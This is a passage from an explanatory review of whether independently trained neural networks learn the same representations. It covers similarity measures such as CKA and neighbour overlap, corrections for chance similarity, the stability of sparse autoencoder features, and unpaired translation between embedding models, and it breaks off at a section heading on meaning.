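The remedy is to hide almost all the variables in some training examples. In a small simulation with 63 variables, Cai and Shi calculated that halving the error in the shares would take about a billion steps if every example left 31 variables visible. When 10% of the examples left only one variable visible, the predicted time fell to 770 steps, and exact gradient descent took 776.

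Next-token prediction largely avoids the problem if it begins at the start of each document, because the first predictions have almost no context. The losses on the tokens then add up to the loss on the whole document. But the training signal is still weak, because a model that behaves as if the shares were 90% and 10% when they are equal increases its loss by only about 0.51 per document, or 0.0005 per token in a document of 1,000 tokens. As with the rearranged clusters, the average loss can be very low while the model still gets something important wrong.

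### Coverage and robustness

If pretraining on varied data taught a model the right features, later training on a narrow dataset should produce a classifier that also works on other data. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* with CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions, usually from at least 400 million pairs. They studied methods that train CLIP further on some styles of picture and tested the resulting models on another style, using five of the DomainBed datasets on which invariant risk minimization had done poorly.

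Before the further training, the researchers measured how closely CLIP's representation of each test image matched its representation of the correct label, in a caption such as "a photo of a bird". This alignment score predicted accuracy after the further training very well. Accuracy was close to zero for some of the poorly aligned images and nearly perfect for the best aligned. A test image's similarity to the nearest picture in a large pretraining dataset predicted accuracy much less well. So learning to connect an image with the right label mattered more than having a similar-looking image in the pretraining data.

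Teterwak and colleagues then divided the test images into well-aligned and poorly aligned groups. On the well-aligned images, some methods did better than a model trained on the test style. On the poorly aligned images, every method performed poorly, and a leading recent method did slightly worse than a combination of older ones. Further training on several styles mostly preserved the features the model already had and added few new ones that worked in an unfamiliar style.

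Some of the poorly aligned images may be ambiguous, badly drawn or mislabelled, which would make them hard for any method. The study doesn't establish why some images were better aligned than others, so it can't show that adding more sources to the pretraining data would have fixed the poorly aligned ones.

Experiments that change the pretraining data are better evidence on that point. Teterwak and colleagues cite work by Fang and colleagues (2022), who found that the diversity of the pretraining data was critical to performance on four image benchmarks, including one of sketches and one of objects in unusual positions. This supports using varied data to make models robust, but it doesn't show that only one representation is possible, because two equally robust models can store their concepts differently.

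## Whether independently trained models converge

When two language models make identical predictions, their representations are guaranteed to match only at the last layer, and only up to a linear map. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, by Huh and colleagues, makes the much bolder claim that networks with different architectures, training objectives and even kinds of data represent data in increasingly similar ways as they improve. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. Here the shadows are photographs and sentences, and the networks are supposedly converging on a statistical model of the world behind them.

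If this is right, broad training may largely determine which representations a model learns in practice, even where no theorem guarantees it. Much of the dispute since 2024 has been about how to measure similarity, because different measures give different results for the same models.

### Why models might converge

Besides the argument that many tasks leave few solutions, Huh and colleagues suggest two other causes of convergence, capacity and simplicity. If there is a best representation, two large networks are more likely to come close to it than two small ones, which may each learn a different approximation. Networks also tend to find simple fits to their data, and Huh and colleagues expect this tendency to grow with size. The capacity argument depends on there being one best representation, but because of the rotation problem, there may be infinitely many equally good ones.

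They also prove convergence in an idealised world of discrete events. A network learns to distinguish pairs of observations that occurred close together from pairs drawn at random. At the optimum, the dot product of two representations is

f(a)·f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + constant,

where P(a, b) is the probability of observing a and b close together. Suppose cows make up 10% of observations, grass makes up 20%, and 8% of nearby pairs are a cow followed by grass. If cows and grass were unrelated, the figure would be 2%, so the logarithm is log 4, or about 1.4. If every event has exactly one photograph and one sentence, these probabilities are the same for pictures and for text. A network trained on either therefore learns the same dot products, apart from the constant. The constant cancels out of the distances between representations, so the two networks can differ only by a rotation,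 a reflection or a shift.

Real photographs and sentences do not correspond one to one. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that a photograph can hardly convey a belief in the freedom of speech. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) add in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* that the formula has no clear relevance to ordinary language models. They also point out that a representation of about 4,000 numbers could reproduce the co-occurrence statistics of billions of inputs only if those statistics had an unusually simple structure, and they know of no evidence for such a structure.

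### Two similarity scores

Huh and colleagues measure similarity by neighbour overlap. For each input, they find the k inputs whose representations are closest to its own in one model, then do the same in the other model. The score is the fraction of neighbours that appear in both lists, averaged over all inputs. If the ten nearest neighbours of a cow photograph in a vision model and the ten nearest neighbours of its caption in a language model share two items, that pair scores 0.2.

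The main alternative is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) applied to neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. It first measures how similar every pair of inputs is within each model, then compares the two patterns of similarity. Let X and Y hold the two models' activations, with one row per input and the average of each column subtracted. The linear version is

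CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

Suppose a network stores the size and brightness of four photographs as (2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, 1) and (−2, −1). Each photograph's nearest neighbour is the one with the same size, at a distance of 2. A second network stores the same values but with brightness multiplied by three. The photograph with the same size is now 6 away and the one with the same brightness is 4 away, so every nearest neighbour changes and the overlap at k = 1 is 0. For CKA, XᵀX has 16 and 4 on its diagonal, YᵀY has 16 and 36, and XᵀY has 16 and 12, with zeros elsewhere. The score is 400/(16.5 × 39.4), or about 0.62. The table adds two alternatives to the second network.

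| What the second network stores | Neighbour overlap (k = 1) | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Size and brightness, rotated | 1 | 1 |
| Size and 1.5 × brightness | 1 | 0.96 |
| Size and 3 × brightness | 0 | 0.62 |

All three networks contain the same information as the first, and a linear map converts each of them into the first. CKA stays the same when a representation is rotated, reflected, shifted or rescaled as a whole, but it can change when one feature is stretched relative to another. Neighbour overlap stays the same under any change that leaves the lists of neighbours intact, including some nonlinear changes.

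Making a similarity score ignore more kinds of change does not always improve it. Kornblith and colleagues point out that a score that ignores both rotations and the separate rescaling of each feature must ignore every invertible linear map. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) notes that batch normalisation, a common training step, applies such a map and changes how a network behaves, so it is unclear whether a score should ignore that map.

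Huh and colleagues chose neighbour overlap partly because CKA showed only a very weak trend in their early tests. They also thought the exact similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, might not matter.

In their main experiment, they gave 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models. They computed the overlap at k = 10 for every pair of layers and kept the highest score. Language models that predicted text better shared more neighbours with vision models, and better vision models shared more with language models. In a separate comparison of 78 vision models, those that solved more of 19 tasks were also more similar to one another.

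The highest score between a vision model and a language model was about 0.16, so on average fewer than two of the ten neighbours matched. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the score reflects strong alignment obscured by noise or weak alignment with major differences still to explain.

### Similarity by chance

A score of 0.16 is still well above chance. If two representations are unrelated, each of an input's k nearest neighbours in one model has a probability of k/(n − 1) of also being among its k nearest neighbours in the other, where n is the number of inputs. For k = 10 and n = 1,024, the expected overlap is about 0.01, however many numbers each representation contains.

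The chance level of CKA depends on the models. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that it rises with the width of the representations, because wide representations have many directions and some will line up by accident in a limited sample. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give an exact formula for the average CKA after someone randomly reassigns the captions to the pictures:

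√(r₁r₂) / (n − 1).

r₁ and r₂ are the effective dimensions of the two models, meaning the number of directions in which each model's activations really vary. With 1,024 inputs, the chance level is about 0.10 if each model has 100 effective dimensions and about 0.49 if each has 500. A larger model can therefore look more similar to other models just because it is wider.

Searching for the best-matching pair of layers also tends to inflate the similarity score. If one model has 24 layers and the other has 32, there are 768 pairs, and the best of 768 scores will tend to be higher than a typical one even if the models have nothing in common. Deeper models have more pairs, and so more chances of a high score.

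Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling. They randomly reassign the captions to the pictures, using the same shuffle for every layer, and repeat the whole search for the best pair of layers. After many shuffles, they set a threshold that random pairings exceed only about 5% of the time. Scores below the threshold become 0, and any other score s becomes

(s − threshold) / (1 − threshold).

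A score of 0.30 with a threshold of 0.20 becomes 0.125, while a perfect score stays at 1.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same 1,024 pictures and captions as Huh and colleagues. The correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that responds mainly to the distances between nearby inputs showed no alignment after the correction. They conclude that models increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on how far apart they are, and call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

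The Aristotelian version is weaker because two models that agree on every distance must also agree on every neighbour, but the reverse is not true. Gröger and colleagues acknowledge that finding little evidence of global convergence doesn't prove its absence.

### Agreement on broad categories

Among 1,024 pictures, the ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1%, and some may not be very close. If the collection has only two cars, a vision model and a language model might both place them next to each other. In a collection with many more cars, the nearest neighbour in the vision model may be a car photographed from the same angle, while in the language model it may be one whose caption mentions the same make.

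Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, tested this by enlarging the collection of possible neighbours. The overlap between one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pictures to 0.008 with 15 million. This is still far above chance, but the two models hardly ever share close neighbours in the larger collection. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so having more candidates doesn't by itself explain the fall.

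The overlap stayed stable as the collection grew when Koepke and colleagues kept k at 1% of its size, which is 150,000 neighbours in a collection of 15 million. They conclude that vision and language models agree on broad categories but organise the details differently.

Short captions explain only part of this gap. Huh and colleagues found that fuller captions increased the overlap, and expected the information shared by images and captions to limit how similar the models could become. Koepke and colleagues therefore generated captions of up to 500 words for a standard set of photographs and compared how each model ranked the distances between all pairs of pictures. Agreement improved with longer captions but levelled off at 100 to 250 words, at 51 to 58% of the agreement between two vision models.

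Within single categories, the figure was 77 to 85%. This is less consistent with the idea that the models agree on categories and differ in the details, because much of the disagreement in the full ranking must involve pictures from different categories.

The trend with capability also looks weaker in newer models. Koepke and colleagues repeated the original test with 55 language models. When they measured capability by reasoning and knowledge tests, the line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' overlap less accurately than the newer models' average did. The trend partly continued when they used two measures closer to text prediction. They varied only the language models, so better vision models might still increase the overlap.

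Global structure can be compared without comparing distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that neighbour overlap checks only which inputs belong together, whereas CKA also depends on how similar they are. The paper instead compares minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs, and two trees can be compared by which links they share, ignoring the links' lengths. Across the 204 pairs of models, the fraction of shared links generally rose with model size, even after the shuffling correction.

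You and colleagues then gave less weight to a match if the two models disagreed about the distance. Under a moderately strict version, a link that was 10% longer in one model than in the other counted for 0.39 of a match. This reduced neighbour overlap to 39% of its original value and tree overlap to 35%. Any stricter requirement has to lower the scores, but the trend with model size also flattened as the requirement became stricter, which is more informative.

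Bangachev and colleagues suggest why models might share neighbours but not distances. Suppose every input has a short list of attributes, such as "animal", "outdoors" and "grass", and a model represents the input by adding up one direction for each attribute. If the directions are nearly perpendicular, inputs that share many attributes will be close together in every model. The distances can still differ, because one model may give more weight to "animal" and another to "outdoors".

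To test this, they trained sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each representation as a combination of a few features from a long list. Neighbour overlap between models was usually higher for the lists of active features than for the original representations, especially when one model used images and the other text. This supports the idea that the models share some attributes. It doesn't show that these are the attributes people use, and sparse autoencoders have known faults, such as features that mix several meanings.

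### Whether the correction removes too much

Shi and colleagues reply that these studies reach different conclusions because some test for stronger agreement than others. If two models agree on all distances, they also agree on the order of those distances, and therefore on neighbours and spanning trees. The Platonic hypothesis is about the strongest kind of agreement, but its main evidence is about agreement on neighbours, which is one of the weakest kinds.

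They also argue that the shuffling correction can erase a real trend. The threshold depends mostly on the layers with the highest chance level, which may not be the layers that produced the best score. Suppose a small model's best CKA is 0.30 with a threshold of 0.10, and a large model's is 0.35 with a threshold of 0.25. The corrected scores are 0.22 and 0.13, so the small model looks more similar to the vision model after correction. The correction can still validly test whether either score is better than chance, but it is a poor way to compare the two.

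Shi and colleagues checked this in four families of language models. The table gives the rank correlation between a language model's size and its best CKA with vision models, averaged over the vision models.

| Language models | Before the correction | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend remained only in Pythia, the only one of the four families where the scores grew faster than the thresholds. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best pair, the trend in corrected CKA kept its direction in all four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

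However, their own evidence for it is fragile. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA comparisons use only three model sizes each, too few for any trend to be statistically significant. The trends can also depend heavily on how the activations are prepared, even for neighbour overlap, where the trend survived the shuffling correction. When extreme values were cut off, as in Huh and colleagues' method, the BLOOMZ trends at middle layers were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap. Without that step, they were −1.00 and −0.92.

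Shi and colleagues also attribute at least part of the fall that Koepke and colleagues found to an input's ten nearest neighbours being closer to it in a larger collection. This mostly redescribes the result, since Koepke and colleagues also say that larger collections test finer detail, and the models still disagree at that level. Shi and colleagues' point about spanning trees is more damaging. A minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and about 88% of the links shared by the vision and language trees were of this kind, so tree overlap is mostly neighbour overlap again. The remaining links matched more often than chance, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that they matched more often in larger models.

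### Shared data, shared architecture or a shared world

Two models might have similar representations because they learned from the same data, because they have the same architecture, or because their data describe the same world. Only the last explanation would support the Platonic hypothesis. Comparing the results with those for shuffled captions cannot separate these explanations, because it corrects only for the similarity expected between unrelated representations.

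Another result from Shi and colleagues shows how much shared training conditions can matter. When they increased a collection of pictures from 256 to 16,384 with k fixed at 10, pairs of Pythia models that differed only in random seed kept about 96% of their neighbour overlap. Pairs of vision models kept roughly 42%, and pairs of a vision model and a language model kept about 9%. The Pythia pairs shared both data and architecture, though, so this does not show which of the two mattered more.

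Some evidence suggests that models don't need the same training data to converge. Huh and colleagues cite a 2015 experiment by Lenc and Vedaldi, who connected the early layers of one vision network to the later layers of another through a learned linear layer. The combined network still worked well when one half came from a network trained on pictures of objects and the other from a network trained on pictures of places. However, both networks were of the same general kind, and the connecting layer could undo any linear difference between their representations.

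The amount of data seems to matter too. Bangachev and colleagues compared 435 pairs of representations and found greater similarity when both models in a pair had been trained on a lot of data. Language models and text-embedding models also agreed more about common words than about rare ones. Their disagreement was roughly proportional to one over the square root of a word's frequency, as expected from sampling error. More data might therefore remove some of the remaining differences. But none of these comparisons isolates the effect of overlap between two models' training data.

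Architecture affects representations even when the task is the same. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) compared recurrent networks trained on the same tasks and found that their representations clustered by architecture, both under CKA and under a score unaffected by linear maps. This weakens the image and caption results as evidence of a shared world, because the 17 vision models and the language models in those tests were all transformers. Comparisons with untrained networks can show how much similarity comes from architecture alone.

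Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) came closer to isolating one cause in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*. A world model predicts how an environment will change after an action. Their models combined a frozen encoder, which turned each video frame into numbers, with a predictor, which learned to forecast the next frame's numbers. They changed only the encoder, keeping the same predictor architecture and the same five simulated environments, including a maze and a rope. They then measured the neighbour overlap between each predictor and a reference predictor that used an encoder called DINOv2.

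Over ten rounds of training, predictors with two other transformer encoders became more similar to the reference in most of the environments. A predictor with a convolutional encoder, ResNet, stayed much less similar.

The encoders were already somewhat alike, so the similarity between the predictors might have come from them. To check this, Li and colleagues measured the overlap in the encoders and in the predictors after one and ten rounds of training. It was usually lower in the predictors after one round than in the encoders, but had often risen again by the tenth. The predictors had not generally become more like their own encoders between those rounds, so training on the same environment did create some new similarity.

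The result for ResNet is harder to interpret. Li and colleagues attribute it to architecture, but ResNet was also a worse encoder for most of the tasks. With ResNet, 26% of attempts at a pushing task succeeded, compared with 90% for the reference. Perhaps a better convolutional encoder would have led to convergence. All the predictors also learned from the same data, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a shared world from the effect of shared data.

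Comparing image models with text models is the best test of the shared-world explanation, because a model trained only on pictures and a model trained only on text share no training examples. In a small example, Huh and colleagues arranged colours by how often they occur together in photographs, and separately by what language models had learned from text. Both arrangements roughly matched how people perceive differences between colours.

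People choose what to photograph and what to write about, so a vision model and a language model may both associate cows with grass either because the two occur together in the world or because people like to take and describe pictures of cows in fields. Huh and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers often design AI systems to imitate human reasoning, which could make models converge on human-like representations even if other kinds were possible.

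### What a similarity score can show about identifiability

A perfect CKA score would mean that two models' representations of the tested inputs match up to rotation, reflection, shift and overall scale. The individual axes would still be undetermined because the representations could differ by a rotation.

CKA can be low even when an exact linear map connects two networks, as in the example with four photographs, where it was only 0.62. A low score is therefore no evidence against the theorem of Roeder and colleagues, which allows any invertible linear map. To test the theorem, researchers have to fit the best linear map and measure the remaining error.

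High neighbour overlap doesn't establish linear agreement either. If someone rolls up a carpet covered in dots, each dot keeps its neighbours as long as the layers don't come too close together. But if the dots on the inner half of the roll stand for true statements and those on the outer half for false ones, a linear probe can't separate the two, just as it couldn't after the spiral map.

A high similarity score also doesn't show whether the data or something else in training produced the agreement. Shi and colleagues tested this with linear autoencoders, networks that compress data and then reconstruct it. Many different compressed representations allow equally good reconstruction, because the second half of the network can undo any invertible linear map. With ordinary gradient descent, none of the 48 pairs of runs at any finite sample size came within 0.01 of a perfect CKA score, and neither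 did any of 500 pairs trained with the equivalent of unlimited data. When the researchers added weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, the runs agreed reliably from 4,096 examples upwards.

In these networks, the data determined which directions the autoencoder kept, and weight decay determined how much it stretched each one. Many geometries fit the data equally well, and weight decay selected one of them. Two runs with weight decay would therefore look as though the data allowed only that geometry.

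Different training objectives can also produce different geometries. Shi and colleagues studied two objectives that train a network to recognise related inputs. They proved that, in an idealised model with enough data, the two lead to the same order of distances but not to the same distances. In a simulation that met the theorem's assumptions, it took about 17 billion examples for nearly all pairs of runs to put the distances among eight inputs in exactly the same order. They also trained ordinary image networks with the two objectives on 500,000 pictures, a setting that did not meet those assumptions, and all 64 pairs failed their test even for agreement on neighbours.

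## Whether models share individual features and use them alike

Two networks can get a perfect similarity score on centered kernel alignment (CKA) and still work differently. Suppose both store the size of the animal and the brightness of the day, with exactly the same geometry, but the first network's final layer labels an animal a cow if it is large, and the second's does so if the day is dull. Their CKA score would be 1 because CKA compares only what the networks store. CKA also ignores rotations, so it can't show whether the networks use the same coordinates.

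To find out whether two models have the same concepts, researchers must therefore also determine which units make up each representation and how later layers use those units.

### Features that change with the random seed

The usual tool for finding units is the sparse autoencoder. It rewrites a model's activations *h* as a sum of directions from a long list:

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_F d_F.

An encoder computes the strengths z, nearly all of which are zero for any one input, and a decoder holds the directions d. Researchers call each direction, together with its strength, a feature. They look at the texts where a feature is strongest and try to describe it, for example as "adverbs of frequency".

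Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested how much this list depends on the autoencoder's random starting weights. They kept the language model, the data and the order of the data fixed, and changed only the seed. They paired the features of two autoencoders one to one so that the paired directions were as similar as possible, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. They counted a pair as shared if it appeared in both pairings and its directions were within about 45 degrees of each other in both.

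Autoencoders for Pythia-160M shared 42% of their roughly 33,000 features, and those for the larger Llama 3 8B shared 30% of their 131,000. Even with nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight.

Many of the unmatched features still made sense. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. The most similar feature in the other run responded to fragments of words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a list of features is a useful way to divide up the activations, but should not be treated as the complete list of features a model really uses.

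### Whether the model or the tool is unstable

The language model was the same in every run, so differences between models can't explain these disagreements. Paulo and Belrose attribute them to the autoencoder's training, which can reach many different solutions. But measurements can also disagree because what they measure has no single right answer, as in the rotation problem.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence of this second cause. The researchers trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each feature had a close match in the other runs. About 52% of the features recurred in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% recurred in at most 5%. The unstable features mostly responded to spelling and punctuation, while the stable ones more often responded to phrases and meanings. Removing unstable features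 harmed GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable ones.

Although the individual unstable directions changed from run to run, together they occupied roughly the same part of the activation space each time. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern with artificial data in 32 dimensions. Eighty of the true features had their own directions, and another twenty lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the eighty almost perfectly in every run, but a feature from the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. Because so many features share the plane, many different sets of directions can reconstruct the same points. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that this explains every unstable feature in a real model.

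They also trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable features fell sharply, although automatically generated descriptions of the features could still score well. So the stability found in the trained GPT-2 depends on something the model learned. The instability seems to come partly from the autoencoders and partly from regions of the model's representation that have no preferred axes.

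A considerable share of the instability comes from the autoencoder's design. Most of the autoencoders above were TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of the strongest features for each input. Older ReLU autoencoders instead penalise the total strength of the features. In Gerasimov and colleagues' tests, only 0.3% of the ReLU autoencoder's features were unstable, but it explained 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for TopK.

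The features an autoencoder finds also depend on how much data it is trained on. In Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, autoencoders trained on 5 million tokens rebuilt the activations of the language model Gemma-2-2B almost as well as one trained on 500 million. But with one common design, only 2% of their features closely matched those from the 500-million-token run, rising to 29% with 50 million tokens. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features. More data may not fully solve the problem, since the share of unstable features in Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

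### Attempts to make features consistent

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers should routinely measure whether features recur, and that features can recur much more than pessimists think. They rely partly on the classical result for sparse concepts, under which the list of features is unique, apart from order and scale, if few features are active at once, their directions are sufficiently independent, and the data cover enough combinations of them.

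On language-model activations, the matched features of their TopK autoencoders had an average similarity of about 0.80. This differs less from the 30% for Llama than it appears to, because 0.80 is an average and the 30% is a share of features. If 60% of the features matched perfectly and the rest had a similarity of 0.5, the average would also be 0.80.

In a test with 16 artificial features, Song and colleagues' TopK autoencoder scored 0.97 for recovering the true features, compared with 0.63 for the older type of autoencoder. On real models, however, two studies, one by Paulo and Belrose and one by Gerasimov and colleagues, found the older type more stable. This may be because Song and colleagues gave the TopK autoencoder the true number of features and the true number active at once, and nobody knows these numbers for a language model.

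Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from several autoencoders, kept those that recurred most often, and used them to start a new autoencoder. After brief further training, the new autoencoder was more stable than an ordinary one and reconstructed activations about as well. This training also made some of its features less stable, which suggests that the unstable directions help with reconstruction.

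In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) defend the idea that features are real units. They assume that a model builds every representation from a fixed list of "atomic" features, using at most K at a time, and that the inputs include many varied examples of every combination of K features. They prove that any shorter list that still describes every input exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many features. For example, someone who often sees a tree beside a sidewalk might invent the single word "sidewalktree". To describe a tree standing alone, that person would need a second word meaning "without the sidewalk", so separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" are more economical.

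If the theory is right, a small autoencoder will find the most common atoms, and larger ones will keep them and add rarer ones. Peng and colleagues tested this on two text-embedding models, which turn each text into a single vector. About 70% of the features in lists of roughly 4,000 had matches in all five larger lists, the largest of which had 131,072 features. Autoencoders trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59% of their features. The overlap for principal components was usually 0% and never above 15%.

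This is some evidence that a model's units don't depend on the data used to look for them. But each comparison involved a single embedding model and varied the texts used to examine it, not the texts used to train it, so the experiment can't show that a second model would have the same atoms.

Lan and colleagues (2024), cited by Ghosh and colleagues, found that the spaces spanned by features are similar across different language models. Wang and colleagues (2025), cited by Gerasimov and colleagues, matched features between different architectures. Counting shared features is harder because the count also depends on the autoencoders used to find them. If two autoencoders trained on the same model share only 30% of their features, then finding 30% shared between two different models is no evidence that the models differ.

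### Translation without paired examples

Researchers can compare two models without choosing any features, by translating one model's representations into the other's. This is fairly easy with paired data, meaning both models' vectors for the same texts. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did it without any pairs in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*.

They took a million short passages from a collection of questions and Wikipedia answers and embedded them with one model. They embedded a different million passages from the same collection with another model. Their translator, vec2vec, is a network that maps both sets of vectors into a shared space and back out again. Its training combines several demands:

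- A second network should be unable to tell translated vectors from real ones.
- A vector translated to the other model and back should return to where it started.
- Translation should preserve the dot products between vectors, and so roughly how similar each pair of texts is.

A translation counted as correct if the translated vector was closer to the second model's vector for the same text than to its vectors for the other 8,191 texts in the batch. Between models built on different base networks, translations were correct 82 to 100% of the time. Vectors left untranslated almost never passed this test. A matching method that had both models' vectors for the same texts, but not which vectors belonged to the same text, also failed almost completely.

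Jha and colleagues also report cosine similarities of 0.74 to 0.87 for these pairs, but those numbers are less informative. When they translated from the Granite model to GTE, vec2vec reached 0.87 and the failed matching method still reached 0.85. GTE's vectors evidently all point in fairly similar directions, so a translation can be close to the right vector without identifying the text.

If the vectors formed a round Gaussian cloud, the rotation problem would prevent any method from finding the right translation without pairs. Since a method did find it, the clouds must be irregular in much the same way in both models, which is a much stronger similarity than a slight overlap between lists of neighbours.

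Being able to translate between two models' representations doesn't imply that the models have the same units, because a translator can convert "size plus brightness" into size as easily as it can copy size. Jha and colleagues also limit their conjecture to models with the same training objective and the same kind of data.

The results were weaker further from the training conditions. On medical records, accuracy ranged from 1 to 60% between models with different base networks. Between text models and CLIP, which learned from images as well as text, it ranged from 0 to 72%. Training was also unreliable. In a test of one pair of unrelated models, only 3 of 15 runs reached 80% accuracy within the time allowed. Jha and colleagues used the best of several runs for their main results. Runs may fail only because the optimisation went wrong, so we can't conclude from the low accuracies that the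 geometry differs.

### Similar representations and different reasoning

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, asked whether language models with similar representations also reason alike. They gave 16 models from eight families 800 problems on mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions, and compared the models' activations, mainly with centered kernel alignment (CKA).

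Usama and Chang divided each model's layers at the point where a probe could first predict whether the model would answer correctly. The average CKA between models was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. They conclude that models encode problems similarly but produce answers differently.

This conclusion goes further than the evidence, because a low CKA score doesn't rule out a close linear match, such as the one Roeder and colleagues found between the last layers of GPT-2 models. Elsewhere in the paper, Usama and Chang also report a score of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274.

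They also found that models were more alike on problems that most of them failed (0.897) than on problems that most of them solved (0.830). If models converge because they are all learning the truth about the world, the opposite seems more likely. But the direction depended on the subject. The gap was 0.110 in science, 0.084 for misconceptions and 0.007 for common sense, but −0.122 in mathematics. These four gaps average only about 0.02.

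Chance similarity may also contribute to the overall gap. The hard group had 201 problems and the easy group had 224. If each model had 100 effective dimensions in both groups, the chance level of CKA would be 0.50 for the hard group and 0.45 for the easy one. But chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because neighbour overlap showed a gap of about the same size and its chance level is only 2 to 3%.

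In the study's most surprising result, networks with random weights were more alike than trained ones, with an average CKA of 0.864 against 0.612. Neighbour overlap was also higher for the random networks, at 0.592 against 0.435. Chance overlap with 800 problems is below 1%, so the similarity between untrained networks is real, even though they have learned nothing. Two problems that share many words will probably produce similar activations in almost any transformer.

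The shuffling correction wouldn't remove this similarity, because the networks respond to the same inputs. A high corrected score between two language models could therefore still reflect their architecture. This is less of a concern when one model receives pictures and the other captions. It is also unclear how far training drives models apart, since the trained models scored 0.944 in their middle layers. The comparison probably depends on which layers are averaged.

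Usama and Chang came closest to testing reasoning when they examined how models use shared information. They trained a probe on one model's activations to predict whether that model's answer would be right, then applied it to another model. The probe was correct 66% of the time on the second model, barely better than the 62.9% from always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions the probe used changed only 1.5% of answers, and 5.5% in a larger test on problems that at least ten models had solved.

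Usama and Chang infer that models share information about correctness without using it. But a signal that an answer is likely to be right need not help produce that answer, so removing the signal might change little even if two models reasoned identically. A proof by Braun and colleagues (2025), which Usama and Chang cite, gives firmer support to the general point that models can share representations without using them alike. It shows that how similar two deep linear networks' representations are can be completely unrelated to how similarly the networks behave.

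### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* examines the opposite case, in which two networks behave identically but differ inside. Its main example is a pair of networks that draw the same skull. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors "bred" pictures by choosing their favourites from sets of 15, and an evolutionary algorithm then altered the networks that produced them. The second had the same architecture but started with random weights, and the researchers trained it by ordinary gradient descent to reproduce the finished picture.

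The paper calls the trained network fractured because it handles the two sides of the face separately, and entangled because things that should vary independently affect one another. Changing any weight in the trained network distorted the whole picture, whereas in the evolved network, changing one weight widened the mouth and changing another made the skull wink.

Rotation alone is unlikely to explain why the trained network looks less orderly than the evolved one. To check whether the trained network would look just as orderly along different axes, the researchers examined its activations along their principal components. They also changed the weights in random directions, which doesn't depend on any choice of axes. The trained network's pictures still lost their coherence, while the evolved network's pictures still varied in sensible ways.

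More examples of the same picture couldn't have distinguished the two networks, because the training data already covered every pixel. But these are tiny networks trained on one image, and storing symmetry only once has little benefit when there is a single skull to draw. It might save a lot of capacity in a network that had to draw thousands of faces. The researchers call their setting a toy domain and leave open whether training on many skulls would unify the representation or just produce more fractures with a lower error.

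The evidence from large models is suggestive but indirect. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three trials, but failed every time with three chickens, two ducks and four geese. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. It may have learned one general method of adding, or enough separate methods to cover the common cases, but its answers alone don't show which.

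The cause of the difference between the skull networks is also uncertain. When other researchers used the same evolutionary algorithm to target a Picbreeder picture directly, the resulting networks were more bloated than the originals, so gradient descent is probably not the only cause. Symmetry appeared in the skull's ancestry long before anything that looked like a face, and later pictures inherited it. People chose those ancestors, and people tend to like symmetry. The evolved network may therefore owe some of its human-looking organisation to those choices, which were not available to the network trained on the finished picture.

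## When a stable representation has a determinate meaning

Suppose every training run gave a network the same coordinate for cows, and later layers always used it in the same way. The coordinate might still stand for cows, for cow-shaped patterns of light, or for whatever people tend to label "cow". If these always occurred together in training, agreement between runs couldn't show which one the coordinate stands for.

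### Structure, covariation and error

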